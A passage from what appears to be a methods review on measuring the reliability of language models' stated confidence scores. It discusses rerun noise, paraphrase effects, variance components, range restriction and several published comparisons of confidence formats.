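Even with greedy decoding, numerical non-determinism can change the output when a prompt is rerun. Computers round the results of their calculations, so the order of additions can affect the last digits. In double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A provider's computers may do the calculations for the same prompt in a different order each time. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and all the later tokens can then change too. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026)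 cites a study in which accuracy at temperature 0 varied between runs with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

The remaining source is silent updates, which Lin considers the greatest threat to reproducibility. If the provider replaces the model behind an unchanged name, a retest a month later compares two models. This is more like a person changing between tests than like measurement error. An immediate retest cannot detect it, so reports of retest reliability should include the interval and the exact model version.

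Lin recommends using a programming interface instead of a chat website, because websites may add memory or custom instructions. Some research software also stores replies and returns them when a prompt is repeated, which would produce perfect agreement without rerunning the model. Lin suggests turning this storage off or adding a unique identifier to each prompt. Turning it off seems preferable, because identifiers change the prompts slightly and so introduce a little variation from the wording facet.

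High agreement at temperature 0 can be misleading because, as Messing points out, greedy decoding hides the variation seen under sampling without removing the uncertainty behind it. Suppose that, when asked for its confidence, a model gives "90" a probability of 0.40, "80" a probability of 0.35 and "70" a probability of 0.25. Greedy decoding produces 90 every time. Under random sampling at temperature 1, the scores average 81.5, with a standard deviation of 7.9 points. In classical terms, the true score is 90 if repetitions use greedy decoding and 81.5 if they use sampling. If the provider reveals the token probabilities, a researcher can calculate the average of 81.5 without rerunning the prompt.

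### How well do reruns agree?

Reliability figures for confidence scores themselves are hard to find. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated their experiment five times with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They describe the answers and confidence as nearly identical, with fewer than 2% of answers changing in each repetition. This is evidence of stability, but "nearly identical" is not a reliability coefficient, and both models are now old.

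Most of the evidence on newer models comes from tasks in which they rate or classify text. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the same material three times at temperature 0. The intraclass correlation was 0.977, and 94% of the scores were identical in all three runs. Raising the temperature to 0.3 made little difference. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), three GPT variants and Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored the same conversations repeatedly. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, ranged from 0.886 to 0.969.

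Other results are lower. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) reports a kappa of about 0.77 to 0.80 between DeepSeek-V4 Pro's runs of the same task. At a temperature of 1.5, both runs failed completely. *How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment* (2025) found that GPT-4o at a low temperature had the highest retest coefficient for ratings of clinical reasoning, 0.87.

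Even with the temperature set to 0, models differ in how consistently they repeat their answers. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) compared two rounds of classifying German survey responses at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. Mistral NeMo repeated every classification, while Llama 3.2 had coefficients of 0.94 to 0.95.

These figures suggest that rerun noise is often small at low temperatures, but they may not carry over to confidence scores. A model choosing among a few categories can vary less than one writing a number from 0 to 100. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to collecting ratings of words from models, suggests calculating Cronbach's alpha across reruns at a temperature above 0. This would be easy to do for confidence, but a one-way intraclass correlation suits the design slightly better because the numbering of the reruns is arbitrary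 when calls are independent. Its single-score form describes the reliability of the score a user gets from one call.

Without reruns, it is hard to tell how much of the difference between two prompts' scores is due to their wording. Meyer and colleagues could not set the temperature for Claude Sonnet 5, so it ran at the provider's default. Its scores changed by an average of 0.053 with the paraphrase and 0.066 when the researchers asked for the probability of being wrong. They did not report how much the scores changed when they sent the same request twice, so some of these changes may be rerun noise.

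The opposite mistake is to treat agreement between reruns as evidence of agreement between wordings. In the titanium example, rerunning any one of the prompts should have given the same score each time, even though the scores from different prompts disagreed completely. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, describes a pilot study in which a model scored 20 responses twice, with identical results. Zhu points out that the resulting coefficient of 1.000 would have been the same however bad the judge was.

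### Splitting the variance

Generalizability theory handles several facets by giving each one its own share of the variance. Suppose a researcher asks about every question in every wording on several occasions. With *Q* for questions, *W* for wordings and *R* for reruns, the variance of a single score is

Var(*X*) = σ²(*Q*) + σ²(*W*) + σ²(*R*) + σ²(*QW*) + σ²(*QR*) + σ²(*WR*) + σ²(*QWR*, *e*)

- σ²(*Q*) is the variance between questions after averaging over all wordings and reruns. If wordings and reruns both count as error, this is the true-score variance.
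- σ²(*W*) comes from constant shifts between wordings, such as the 20 points between B and C.
- σ²(*R*) comes from one rerun scoring higher than another on everything, which could happen after a silent update.
- σ²(*QW*) is the interaction between questions and wordings. It is large if a wording raises the score on some questions and lowers it on others.
- σ²(*QR*) and σ²(*WR*) are the corresponding interactions with reruns. An update might affect only history questions, or only one wording.
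- σ²(*QWR*, *e*) is everything left over, including random sampling.

The terms for reruns make sense only if the first rerun of one prompt has something in common with the first rerun of another, such as the date. If the researcher simply sends every prompt several times in quick succession, the formula reduces to

Var(*X*) = σ²(*Q*) + σ²(*W*) + σ²(*QW*) + σ²(*e*)

where σ²(*e*) is the variance between reruns of the same prompt. With *N* questions, *J* wordings and *M* reruns of each prompt, an analysis of variance gives mean squares for questions (MSQ), wordings (MSW), their interaction (MSQW) and reruns (MSE). The estimates are

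σ²(*e*) = MSE

σ²(*QW*) = (MSQW − MSE) / *M*

σ²(*W*) = (MSW − MSQW) / (*NM*)

σ²(*Q*) = (MSQ − MSQW) / (*JM*).

With only one run per prompt, we can't compute the mean square for error (MSE). The Stanford AIMS Lab explains, for benchmark scores, that the interaction and the noise then merge into one residual, and no statistical method can separate them without repeated trials.

The made-up table had a variance between questions of 159.56, a variance between wordings of 94.67 and a residual of 21.33. Suppose that reruns showed 6 points of the residual to be rerun noise and the other 15.33 to be interaction. The reliability of a single score would depend on what the researcher counts as error:

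| Counted as error | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns | (159.56 + 15.33) / (159.56 + 15.33 + 6) | 0.967 |
| Reruns and interaction | 159.56 / (159.56 + 15.33 + 6) | 0.882 |
| Reruns, interaction and shifts | 159.56 / (159.56 + 15.33 + 6 + 94.67) | 0.579 |

The top row is a retest coefficient for one fixed wording. The interaction counts as true variance there because a wording's effect on a particular question repeats on the next run. The other two rows are the consistency and absolute-agreement coefficients from before. If the same twelve scores had come from a deterministic model, the whole residual would be interaction, so the retest coefficient would rise to 1.000 and the other two would not change.

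Zhu simulated a similar case, in which a deterministic judge scored 210 responses under three phrasings of its instructions. Reruns would have shown no error, but the study still recovered the variance between phrasings, and absolute agreement for a single phrasing averaged 0.865. The coefficient varied widely across simulated studies, with 90% of values between 0.667 and 0.988, because three phrasings give little information about how much phrasings vary. The simulated phrasings only shifted all the scores up or down, whereas real wordings can also affect some questions more than others.

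A small variance component in a published study may not mean that individual scores are stable. Messing divided up the error in an average safety rating over 141 responses and found that prompt wording and rerun noise each contributed less than 0.5%. Messing describes rerun noise as large for individual items, but it mostly cancels in an average over many items and runs. It doesn't cancel in a single confidence score, so someone reading one score needs the variance components before they are divided by the number of items.

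Messing treats prompts as a random sample from a larger set but treats temperature as fixed, since researchers choose a temperature deliberately. The answer scale is probably more like temperature, because a developer picks one scale from a few candidates and has little use for an estimate of the variance across all possible scales.

Researchers can also partition the squared error of a score instead of the score itself. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of mathematics lessons on seven tasks with several kinds of prompt. They partitioned the squared gap between each rating and a measure of how much the teacher's pupils had learned, and found that the choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error. Researchers could do the same with the squared gap between confidence and correctness. That would show whether wording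 affects the accuracy of the confidence scores, which partitioning the scores themselves cannot show.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that under some prompt variants, models failed to state their confidence in a form software could read. If this happens mostly on difficult questions, leaving out the questions without readable scores will change the variance between questions and every coefficient that depends on it.

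### Checking that a paraphrase means the same thing

A difference in results between wordings counts as error only if the wordings mean the same thing. Lin cites a test of whether models understand false beliefs, in which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object in the story was on a box instead of in it. Lin presents this as subtle rephrasing, but the change affects what a character in the story would believe, because people can usually see an object on top of a box. A model that understood the story should therefore have changed its answer.

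A paraphrase can also change a question's meaning by correcting a mistake in it. Someone rewording the titanium question might replace "atomic weight of 22" with "atomic number of 22", and the model's confidence could then rise for good reason.

Messing requires equivalent prompt variants to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and method of scoring. This rules out some changes that look minor, such as adding "If uncertain, say: I don't know", which Kim and colleagues included in one set of instructions. That suited their purpose, but in a reliability study it would let the model avoid the answers that deserve low scores. The requirements also rule out adding an instruction to reason step by step, because the reasoning might give the model new information.

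It is harder to judge whether two requests for confidence are equivalent. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish a degree of belief from a belief about a probability, which suggests that "How confident are you?" and "What is the percent chance that this answer is right?" could have different answers, though they seem interchangeable in ordinary conversation. Meyer and colleagues asked for the probability that the answer was incorrect and subtracted it from one. This works if every answer is either right or wrong. For a disputed question, such as the origin of French fries, which they excluded from their data, a model could reasonably give both "correct" and "incorrect" a low probability.

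Kim and colleagues also checked whether their paraphrases gave away the answer. If *A* is the correct answer, *Q* the original question and *V* a paraphrase, they calculated

Δ*I* = log P(*A* | *V*) − log P(*A* | *Q*).

A paraphrase that raised the probability of the correct answer from 0.30 to 0.60 would have a Δ*I* of log 2, or about 0.69. The Δ*I* values centred near zero, both for wrong answers that at least one paraphrase corrected and for those that no paraphrase corrected.

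This check can become circular in a study of confidence. If the probabilities come from the model under test, P(*A* | *V*) is itself a confidence score for the correct answer. A researcher who dropped every paraphrase with a large Δ*I* would be removing the instability the study was meant to measure, and the remaining wordings would look reliable even if the model's confidence were unstable. It is safer to check for hints by averaging Δ*I* over the whole set of paraphrases, because hints should push the average above zero, while instability could push individual values in either direction.

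Reviewers can avoid the same problem by judging paraphrases before anyone collects scores. They can ask whether every correct answer to one version would also be correct for the other, and whether either version contains a clue or assumption that the other lacks. Wordings that pass are equivalent in meaning, but they need not be parallel forms, because one may still produce higher scores than another.

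## Why can the same instability give a high or a low coefficient?

The four questions in the made-up table average 50, 60, 70 and 80 points over the three wordings, and alpha is 0.96. Suppose the researcher had picked questions on which the model's average confidence differed less, at 59, 63, 67 and 71 points. Wording B would still average 20 points higher than wording C, and every residual would be the same, but alpha would fall to 0.73. With averages of 62, 64, 66 and 68, it would fall to −0.07.

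| Gap between question averages | Mean square for questions | Alpha | Absolute agreement, one wording | Standard error of one score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 500 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 10.8 points |
| 4 points | 80 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 10.8 points |
| 2 points | 20 | −0.07 | 0.00 | 10.8 points |

The residual mean square is 21.3 in every row, so alpha falls only because the questions' average scores are closer together. Psychometricians call this range restriction. If shifts between wordings count as error, a single score is typically off by about 11 points in all three rows.

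The same arithmetic can convert a coefficient from one set of questions to another. The error variance is (1 − reliability) × Var(*X*), so if it is the same in both sets,

reliability in set 2 = 1 − (1 − reliability in set 1) × Var₁(*X*) / Var₂(*X*).

A reliability of 0.90 in a set where the scores have a standard deviation of 20 points becomes 0.375 in a set with the same instability but a standard deviation of 8. Two studies that report these figures may therefore have found the same amount of instability. The formula is only a guide because rewording may change a model's confidence more on some kinds of question than on others.

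An estimated share of variance can be negative, although the true share can't. If the questions hardly differ, subtracting the residual noise from the mean square for questions can give a result below zero. With a gap of 2 points, wording A gives question 2 a lower score than question 4 (60 against 68), while wording B gives it a higher one (78 against 74). The covariances between the columns are −6.67, 6.67 and −1.33, so their average is slightly below zero, and so is alpha.

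Forgetting to reverse a column usually has a much larger effect. If the researcher had used wording C to ask for the chance that the answer was wrong, and had not subtracted the scores from 100, alpha for the original table would be −3.72. With more than a handful of questions, a value slightly below zero suggests that the questions were too alike, while one far below zero suggests a coding mistake.

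### Models that put nearly everything above 90

If every score lies between 90 and 100, the standard deviation can't exceed 5 points, and it reaches 5 only if half the scores are 90 and half are 100. Even then, a reliability of 0.90 requires a standard error below 1.6 points. With a more ordinary standard deviation of 2.5 points, a standard error of 2 points gives a reliability of 0.36, but with a standard deviation of 20 points, the same error gives 0.99. Few users would worry about a 2-point error, so the low coefficient mainly shows that the model's confidence was about the same for everything.

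The ceiling on confidence scores also hides instability, because a wording that usually adds 10 points can't add 10 to a score of 97. The standard error from a set of easy questions may therefore be too small for harder questions, whose scores are further from the ceiling.

When nearly all confidence scores are at the maximum, the coefficient can depend on one or two questions. Suppose a model answers 100 questions under two wordings and gives a confidence of 100 on 98 of them both times. If it gives 50 on the other two both times, the correlation is 1. If it instead gives 50 on only one of the two under the first wording and only the other under the second, with 100 on the remaining one each time, the correlation is −0.01. The model repeats its score on all 100 questions in the first case and on 98 in the second.

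Reliability can also be high for the whole set but poor within the top band. For example, a model might have 80% of its true scores near 95 and 20% near 50, with a standard deviation of 2 points within each group and errors with a standard deviation of 3. The reliability of a single score is then 0.97 for the whole set, because the two groups are 45 points apart, but only 0.31 among the questions near 95. The scores separate the model's doubtful answers from the rest very well, but they are a poor guide to which of two answers in the nineties the model is more confident about. The Stanford AIMS Lab describes a similar problem with benchmarks, which can have high overall reliability and still fail to distinguish the strongest models once those models get nearly every item right.

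### The same effect in tests of people

In the flanker task, people report which way an arrow points while ignoring the arrows around it. Conflicting arrows slow nearly everybody down, which makes the effect easy to replicate. In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) tested students on this and other tasks twice, about three weeks apart. In their first study, the intraclass correlation for reaction times was 0.74 when the arrows agreed and 0.66 when they conflicted. It was only 0.40 for the difference between these two times, which is what researchers usually want to know.

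The difference had a standard error of 15 ms, smaller than the 24 ms and 32 ms for the two reaction times. But subtracting one time from the other removes most of the variation between generally fast and generally slow people, and the participants differed little in other ways. In another task, people saw large letters made of small ones and tended to process the large letters faster. Hedge and colleagues found that the average size of this effect was similar in both sessions, but its intraclass correlation was 0.

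Studies of confidence can run into this problem whenever they use differences. Suppose warning a model that a question is tricky lowers its confidence by about 10 points on every question. This result would be very reproducible, but the size of the drop could have a reliability of zero because it would hardly vary from question to question.

In *Reliability and statistical power*, Krajcsi (2026) argues that there is no paradox once we separate two meanings of reliability. Absolute reliability is the amount of noise, in the units of the measurement, and relative reliability compares that noise with the differences between people. (Absolute reliability here does not mean absolute agreement.) Noise of 30 ms is large if people differ by 5 ms and small if they differ by 200 ms. If all these figures are standard deviations, the relative reliabilities are 0.03 and 0.98.

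Researchers can raise relative reliability by testing a more varied group, which Krajcsi recommends for studies of correlations. They can also change the task. In *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks*, Kucina, Wells and colleagues (2023) added a manipulation that made people process the conflicting information more. A flanker task and a combination of two other tasks then gave reliable estimates of individual differences in fewer than 100 trials each.

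A researcher studying confidence could similarly include questions the model is likely to be unsure about. That makes sense if the model's users will ask such questions too. Otherwise, adding a few extremely easy and a few unanswerable questions would raise the coefficient without making any score more stable.

### A perfect judge with a coefficient of 0.52

Zhu provides the most direct demonstration with a language model, using one that grades written answers. The model graded 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten facts, and each answer contained a random selection of them. Zhu often replaced a missing fact with a sentence on the same subject that asserted something else. Because Zhu had assembled the answers, he or she knew the correct verdict on every fact in advance.

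Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each answer contained each fact. Its replies were usable for 180 answers, and 4.72% of its verdicts on them were wrong. It accepted 10.4% of the missing facts but rejected only 0.1% of those present, and the false acceptances made up almost all its mistakes.

KR-20, the version of alpha for yes/no scores, was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts. A judge that never makes a mistake would therefore get nearly the same mediocre coefficient, so 0.52 can't be taken as the judge's reliability.

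Even perfect judging gives a low coefficient here because the facts were selected at random. An answer that contains one fact is only slightly more likely to contain another, and the average correlation between facts is 0.098. For ten facts, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a coefficient of 10 × 0.098 / (1 + 9 × 0.098), or 0.52.

Zhu also simulated sets of answers whose completeness varied by different amounts. Each answer had its own probability of containing any given fact, drawn from a range centred on 0.5. A range with a width of 0.8 ran from 0.1 to 0.9, and with a width of 0, every probability was 0.5. The table shows the average KR-20 over 60 simulations.

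| Width of the range | No errors | 4.72% errors | 10% errors | 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.000 | 0.007 | −0.011 | 0.015 |
| 0.2 | 0.111 | 0.098 | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| 0.4 | 0.366 | 0.317 | 0.253 | 0.174 |
| 0.6 | 0.575 | 0.522 | 0.451 | 0.325 |
| 0.8 | 0.722 | 0.679 | 0.608 | 0.457 |

At the real judge's error rate, the coefficient varies from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on the set of answers. A judge that is wrong 10% of the time gets 0.451 on one set, and a judge that is wrong 20% of the time gets 0.457 on a more varied set. When the range has no width, the average coefficients are all close to zero. Individual simulations typically give coefficients about 0.1 above or below the average, so many are negative.

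The close match between 0.5223 and 0.5231 was partly luck. Only thirteen questions had usable replies, so the data are compatible with a true difference of 0.05 in either direction. The mistakes also clustered, which raised the coefficient. The simulations are stronger evidence than the match because they show directly how much the choice of answers matters.

Zhu warns against two other statistics for people who want to know whether a pass or fail is correct. One is a dependability index, the ratio

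Φ(λ) = average of (true score − λ)² / average of (observed score − λ)²,

where λ is the pass mark. It lies between 0 and 1 and looks like a probability, but it isn't one. At pass marks from four to seven facts, the model's pass-or-fail decisions were correct 90% to 96% of the time, while the index was between 0.52 and 0.74. For the correct verdicts it was no higher than 0.68. The other statistic, Livingston-Lewis accuracy, estimates how often a decision would match the one based on a much longer checklist. With a pass mark of five, it was 0.81 for the model and 0.78 for the correct verdicts. Applied to a program that accepts answers above a confidence of 70, a statistic like this could show whether the decisions would survive a change of wording, but not whether the accepted answers were right.

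### Cut-offs for an acceptable coefficient

Textbooks often treat 0.7 as the lowest acceptable reliability. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) apply this cut-off to seven models that rate texts and images, and interpret a lower value as a fundamental limitation of the model. Zhu objects that the value also depends on how much the rated material varies in quality.

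The results give some support to the objection. When the seven models judged whether replies in a conversation were understandable, yes or no, their reliability was between 0.34 and 0.53. This could be because the models share a weakness or because nearly all the replies were understandable. The answer scale also mattered. With the same models and replies, reliability for three other qualities of the replies was between 0.57 and 0.87 on a three-point scale and between 0.90 and 0.95 on a five-point scale.

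Choi and colleagues measured sensitivity to the prompt separately from reliability. For each version of a prompt, they calculated how much estimated quality varied among items with the same rating, and then how much this figure changed between versions. They consider a change of up to 0.10 acceptable. For image ratings, the change was between 0.16 and 1.32, yet reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96. When the smaller of two Qwen models rated the understandability of replies, the change was only 0.03, but reliability was 0.53. A fixed cut-off on the coefficient would therefore have accepted the prompt-sensitive ratings and rejected the stable ones.

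### What carries over to confidence scores

Each column in Zhu's table is a fact on a checklist, and the judge received all of them under one wording of its instructions. Nothing about the judge varied, so no calculation on that table could isolate the judge's contribution. A researcher who used a single wording to ask for a model's confidence in ten different claims per answer would have the same problem. The researcher could calculate alpha from the ten columns, but the table would contain no information about how another wording would have affected the model's confidence.

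A table with wordings as its columns does contain that information. It also differs from the checklist table, where each fact is a separate thing to get right and even correct verdicts disagree across columns. Wordings are all meant to ask for the same number, so scores free of error would be identical in every column, and alpha would be 1 as long as the questions' scores differed at all. An alpha below 1 is therefore caused by the wordings or the reruns, but how far below depends on the spread of the questions' scores, as it does for the judge.

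For the judge, Zhu proposes estimating the missing variance in a real study with three phrasings of the instructions. The report would give the variance due to phrasing alongside the absolute-agreement coefficient for a single phrasing, since a working system uses only one. In simulations with random noise in the ratings, the absolute-agreement coefficient averaged 0.92 when phrasing had no effect, 0.89 when the effect was mild and 0.72 when it was large.

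A confidence study could use the same design by keeping the questions and answers fixed and varying only the wording of the request for confidence. More than three wordings would be better, because three give imprecise estimates.

### Errors that the wordings share

Mistakes scattered at random over the table lower alpha. But when they fall on the same rows in several columns, they make those rows look different from the others, which affects alpha in the same way as a real difference. Zhu found that three questions accounted for 46 of the judge's 85 mistakes. KR-20 was 0.52 with these clustered mistakes, and would have been about 0.47 if mistakes had been scattered at random at the same rates.

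Confidence scores could easily have shared errors of this kind. A model might misread a question the same way every time, or be more confident because the question resembles its training text, whether or not its answer is right. Either would raise the score under every wording. The Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a benchmark with an alpha of 0.95 that mostly measures which models had the questions in their training data.

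Reversing the question in one prompt can expose one kind of error that the prompts share. Suppose that on some questions a model tends to write high numbers whatever they stand for. Three prompts that ask for the chance that an answer is right will then produce similar scores. If one prompt instead asks for the chance that the answer is wrong, and the researcher subtracts the reply from 100, the same tendency will lower that score and it will disagree with the others. The Stanford AIMS Lab recommends a similar check, swapping the order of the answers, for judges that favor whichever answer they see first, but neither check would detect a misread question.

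Near-duplicate wordings share almost all their errors, so adding them can raise alpha more than adding new wordings would. In the version of the table with a gap of 4 points, alpha is 0.73. Adding two prompts that differ from wording A only in punctuation and produce exactly the same scores raises alpha to 0.88, although they add no information about how the model responds to rewording. Five wordings that differed from each other as much as A, B and C do would be expected to reach only 0.82.

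In an extreme case from a questionnaire, 99.6% of respondents gave identical answers to two questions about money, and alpha for the pair was 1.00. *Assessing age-friendly urban environments in Indonesia* (2026), which reports the survey, attributes this to overlap between the questions and advises against reading it as strong reliability. *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* (Tavakol and Dennick, 2011) mentions a recommended maximum of 0.90, since a higher value may mean that a test repeats the same question in different words.

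That maximum makes little sense for paraphrases, which are meant to ask the same question in different words. Paraphrases become a problem when they are more alike than the prompts people will use. Choi and colleagues varied their prompts by adding typing errors, inserting line breaks and replacing five words with synonyms. They excluded full rewordings because they regard a substantially reworded prompt as a new instrument. Agreement across their versions therefore indicates robustness to small edits. Two developers who independently wrote a request for confidence would probably produce prompts that differ much more.

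### What to report with a coefficient

Zhu recommends that reports describe the test material wherever a reliability value appears, and Hedge and colleagues print the standard error next to every intraclass correlation. For confidence scores across wordings, a reader needs the following:

- The standard deviation of the question averages and the number of questions. Without them, nobody can tell whether a low coefficient comes from unstable scores or from similar questions.
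- The standard error of a single score in points, and whether it counts shifts between wordings.
- The share of scores at the top of the scale, since a ceiling can lower the coefficient and hide instability at the same time.
- The number of wordings, who or what wrote them, and preferably their full text, so that readers can spot near-duplicates.
- The number of missing or unreadable replies for each wording, and what the researcher did about them.

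Missing replies can change the results a lot. Zhu lost 30 of the 210 answers, including every answer to two of the questions. At a pass mark of five facts, the judge's decisions were correct for 92.8% of the remaining answers, but for only 79.5% of all 210 if an unreadable reply counts as a mistake. The problem grows with the number of wordings, because the usual form of alpha needs a score for every question under every wording. If each of ten wordings independently fails on 5% of the questions, about 40% of the questions will be missing at least one score.

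A short report on the table with a gap of 4 points could read: "Alpha was 0.73 for the average of three wordings, and absolute agreement was 0.14 for one wording. The averages of the four questions had a standard deviation of 5.2 points. The standard error of one score, including shifts between wordings, was 10.8 points. No score was at 100, the researcher wrote all three wordings, and no replies were missing."

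## How reliable is the confidence that models state in words or numbers?

Several research groups have asked language models for the same confidence in more than one way. The correlations between the answers range from slightly below zero to 0.88. The highest come from two requests that differ by a few words, and the lowest from a comparison of a number, a verbal label and a kind of bet. But the first comparison used large commercial models and the second used small open ones, so the difference in models could also help explain the gap.

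### Two requests that mean the same thing

In *Look It Up*, Kale investigated whether models search the web when they are unsure of an answer. That depends on having a stable confidence score, so Kale tested the score on 100 questions drawn at random from a set of 783. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered under two instructions. One asked the model to rate its confidence in the answer between 0 and 1, and the other asked it to accompany the answer with a confidence score between 0 and 1. These are the correlations between the two sets of scores, from the paper's current version, with runs in August 2026:

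| Model | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

With 100 questions, a correlation of 0.84 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.77 to 0.89, and one of 0.88 has an interval of about 0.83 to 0.92. These intervals are rough because they assume normally distributed scores. Without searching, the two models got about a quarter of the full set wrong, so the questions were hard enough to warrant some uncertainty.

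The two instructions share a scale and most of their words, so they should produce similar scores. A correlation also ignores constant shifts, and Kale doesn't give the average score under each instruction, so one could have produced scores 10 points higher than the other. But the models answered each question again under the second instruction, and Kale doesn't say how often the answer changed. Changed answers and rerun noise would both lower the correlation, so the change in wording may have had less effect than the figures suggest.

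Web search raised calibration error from 0.10 to 0.17 for GPT-5 and from 0.08 to 0.21 for Claude. The correlations hardly changed, so the inflated scores were about as repeatable as those given without search.

Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed, which removes one of these complications. They first asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 to write the probability that each of 99 trivia answers was correct. They then paraphrased the request with a scale from 0 to 100, and in a third version asked for the probability that the answer was incorrect. The counts in this table were calculated from their percentages.

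| Model | New request | Average change | Answers that changed by 0.2 or more | Answers that crossed 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Paraphrase | 0.084 | 9 | 9 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Reversed | 0.043 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Paraphrase | 0.053 | 6 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Reversed | 0.066 | 7 | 6 |

An average change of 0.043 could include a few very large changes. The 99 changes for DeepSeek's reversed request add up to about 4.3. If the four largest were 0.9 each, they would account for 3.6 of that, and nearly all the other scores would have stayed the same. If the four largest were only 0.2 each, the other 95 scores would have moved by an average of about 0.04. The published averages are consistent with both cases, which would cause different problems for a program that uses a threshold of 0.8.

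The averages can't be converted into a reliability coefficient either, because Meyer and colleagues report neither the correlations nor the spread of the scores. If the changes for DeepSeek's paraphrase were normally distributed around zero, an average absolute change of 0.084 would mean a standard error of about 0.074 for one score. The reliability would then be 0.86, which would match Kale's correlations, if the scores had a standard deviation of 0.20, but 0.45 if they had a standard deviation of 0.10.

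The new requests also changed how well the scores separated right from wrong answers. The paraphrase raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944, but lowered Claude's from 0.959 to 0.927, and the reversed request lowered Claude's to 0.909. But Claude made only eight mistakes. Moving one of those wrong answers from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change its AUROC by 0.125, so differences this small don't show that one request is better than another.

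Meyer and colleagues also tested whether agreement among sampled answers could replace stated confidence. They scored each answer by how many of three extra answers matched it. This agreement score had an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Claude, compared with 0.956 and 0.937 for the confidence the models stated along with their answers. Averaging the two scores brought no reliable improvement. With three extra answers, the agreement score has only four possible values, and a wrong answer gets the highest one if all three extra answers repeat it.

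### New numbers for the same confidence

A larger change is to alter the range of numbers. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters for their confidence in two ways. One request was for "a decimal probability between 0.0 and 1.0". The other was "How confident are you in your answer?", to be answered with a percentage. They compared the two requests on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with up to ten options. The models got only 16% to 29% of these questions right.

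When models were asked for confidence as a decimal, their average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points. When they were asked for a percentage, the gap was 65 to 77 points for four of the models, a change of less than 10 points for each. Llama-3.2-3B's gap fell from 60 points to 32, but its two averages cover different sets of replies, because only one of the prompts used to get its answers produced enough readable percentage scores to include.

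Similar averages across wordings don't establish reliability. If one wording gives two questions scores of 100 and 80 while another gives them 80 and 100, the averages are equal but the correlation is −1. Karmakar and Chatterjee's comparison achieves its purpose of showing that overconfidence in these models doesn't depend on one request, but it doesn't show whether the same questions received the higher scores each time.

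In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) changed only the numbers at the ends of the confidence scale. They told six models that the bottom of the scale meant no confidence and the top meant absolute certainty. The questions covered general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions.

A model that would have written 90 on the ordinary scale should write 96 on a scale from 60 to 100. If it writes 90 again, its confidence converts to (90 − 60) / 40, or 0.75, which is 15 percentage points lower for the same reply. Dai and Wang found that models tended to stay near the top instead of spreading out over the new range. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's scores covered 12.4% of the ordinary scale but only 7.2% of the one from 60 to 100, or about three of its 40 points.

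An unusual scale can produce impossible probabilities. When asked for a number from 3 to 38, GPT-5.2 went clearly outside the range in 8.6% of its replies and Qwen3-30B in 21.2%. A reply of 50 would convert to a probability of 1.34. A researcher has to discard such replies or cap them at 1, and either choice affects the reliability coefficient.

Dai and Wang also measured metacognitive efficiency, which compares how well confidence separates a model's right and wrong answers with how well it could, given the model's performance on the questions. A value of 1 means that the confidence scores lose none of the available information. GPT-5.2's efficiency was 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 100, 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 20 and 0.69 on a scale from 60 to 100. All six models were most efficient on the 0 to 20 scale, as was a seventh they added for this comparison. The scale can therefore change how useful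 the confidence scores are as well as how high they are. But Dai and Wang didn't correlate the scores from different scales, so we don't know how much the ranking of questions by confidence changed.

### A number, a label and a bet

The most drastic comparison is in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, by Ghosh, Kumar and Garg. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 500 questions from each of six sets, three of factual questions and three of mathematics problems. That makes 15,000 combinations of model and question. They used three formats:

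- a whole number from 0 to 100;
- one of five labels, running from "certain" through "fairly confident", "somewhat unsure" and "mostly guessing" to "no idea";
- a choice between answering and passing, with one point for a correct answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass.

The researchers compared the formats with rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the scores, so the number of points between "certain" and "fairly confident" does not affect the result. Before running the experiment, they set 0.60 as the lowest correlation that would count as agreement between formats.

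| Formats | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.126 |
| Number and choice | −0.069 |
| Label and choice | 0.247 |

The number was usually very high. It was at least 90 in 13,121 of the 15,000 replies, yet the models passed on 26.8% of those same questions. The payoffs show why this is inconsistent. A model that answers with a probability *p* of being right expects to score

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−2) = 3*p* − 2

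points, while passing scores zero. Answering is the better choice whenever *p* is above two-thirds. At 90% confidence, a model should expect to gain 0.7 points by answering.

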